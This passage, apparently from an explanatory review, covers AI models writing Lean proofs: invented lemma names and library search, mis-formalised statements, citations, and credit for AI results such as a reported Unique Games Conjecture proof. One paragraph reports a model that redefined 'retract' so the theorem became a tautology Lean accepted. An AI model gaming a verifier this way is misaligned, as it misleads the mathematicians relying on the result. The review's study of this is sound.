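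A model that invents a name in Lean has to try again, whereas a paper it invents in a prose proof stays there until someone looks for it.

### Does library search reduce invented names?

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of such a correction. Its system asks a model for five proofs of each theorem and, if Lean rejects them all, lets the model try again with Lean's error messages. When Lean reports an unknown name, a search program suggests similar names that exist. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 used a nonexistent lemma name in a proof related to Fermat's little theorem, and the search program supplied a real one that worked.

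Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to prove 69 of 244 competition theorems in its first five attempts, and its attempts at 14 of those 69 contained an invented name. GPT-6 Luna used invented names in its attempts at 11 of the 95 theorems it failed to prove. Removing the search program reduced the number of theorems solved by only one for each model, which is no more than the difference between repeated runs of the full system. The models still received Lean's error messages, so they could often replace the invented name or prove the step another way.

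Library search helped much more in two other tests. In *LeanCat*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 12% of the problems when it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages, and 20% when it could also search Mathlib. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 graduate-level algebra problems, allowing up to 32 rounds of revision. The model solved 47 without search and between 70 and 75 with it, depending on the search method. On 30 advanced Olympiad problems, the same methods raised the number solved only from 8 to 9 or 10. Olympiad problems probably depend less on finding a particular library theorem.

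These three studies show that library search can help models finish proofs, but not how much it reduces fabrication, because none of them counts invented names with and without search. Search may help by replacing invented names with real ones, or by finding useful theorems that the model would not otherwise have used.

*MathAdv* (August 2026) reports that models still sometimes make up names that sound as if they belong to Mathlib. The instructions for the system in *AIProver* (October 2026) warn the model against inventing lemma names and tell it to search the library whenever it is unsure. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, with one tool that checks whether a name exists and another that matches a wrong name to real ones.

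### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may differ from the one the mathematician meant. One exercise in *MA-ProofBench* is to prove that, in a certain kind of space, every closed convex set contains a point nearest to any given point. A literal translation into Lean would be false, because the empty set is closed and convex but contains no points. The original exercise did not state that the set is nonempty, so the translators had to add that condition.

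A model can also change the meaning of the theorem it is proving. For one *LeanCat* problem, a model wrote its own definition of a retract, a basic notion in category theory, and built part of the conclusion into it. This made the theorem a tautology, and Lean accepted the proof. Fixing the statement and all its definitions in advance prevents this, but someone still has to confirm that they mean what the author intended.

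Writing a proof in Lean can be harder for a model than working out the mathematics. On *MA-ProofBench*, GLM-5.1 wrote ordinary proofs that GPT-5.5 judged fully correct for 165 of the 200 theorems. In Lean, it solved no more than 1% of the problems at either level of difficulty, even with 32 attempts per problem. GPT-5.5 may have missed errors in some of the ordinary proofs, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

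### When the theorem is not in the library

A research proof may need a theorem that nobody has yet formalised. The writer can either formalise that theorem's proof or state the theorem as an assumption and have Lean check only what follows from it. The second option does not rule out a fabricated citation. Lean can confirm that the new result follows from "Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper", but someone must still open the paper to check that it contains that proposition.

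This gap is shrinking fast. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on AI and mathematics, described several very large formalisations by AI. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. In a May paper, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but Quanta describes the paper as "riddled with errors".

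Formalising the sources can also reveal mistakes that citation checks miss, because a model can quote a paper accurately and still repeat an error in it. While working on the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

### Credit, and the Unique Games Conjecture

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not who proved it first or whose ideas the proof uses. Feng and colleagues make this point in the paper on Aletheia's design, where they explain why people wrote the final versions of the papers based on its results. They argue that authors are accountable for adequate and accurate attribution, which formal verification cannot guarantee.

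*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version that Lean had checked. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives. This means that a fast algorithm for finding them would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. According to Quanta, about a third of the 372 results came with formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

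The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. On the evening after the release, she wrote that the paper's citations were "often irrelevant and confusing". She also complained that the paper names earlier work without explaining why that work applies, even though known results seem to rule out applying it. The Lean check settles whether the proof works, because Lean accepts no step whose hypotheses fail, but it doesn't help readers judge which earlier papers the proof builds on.

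Moshkovitz did not say that any reference was fabricated, and Aaronson's post describes first impressions rather than an audit. Even an invented reference in the paper would not affect the Lean proof.
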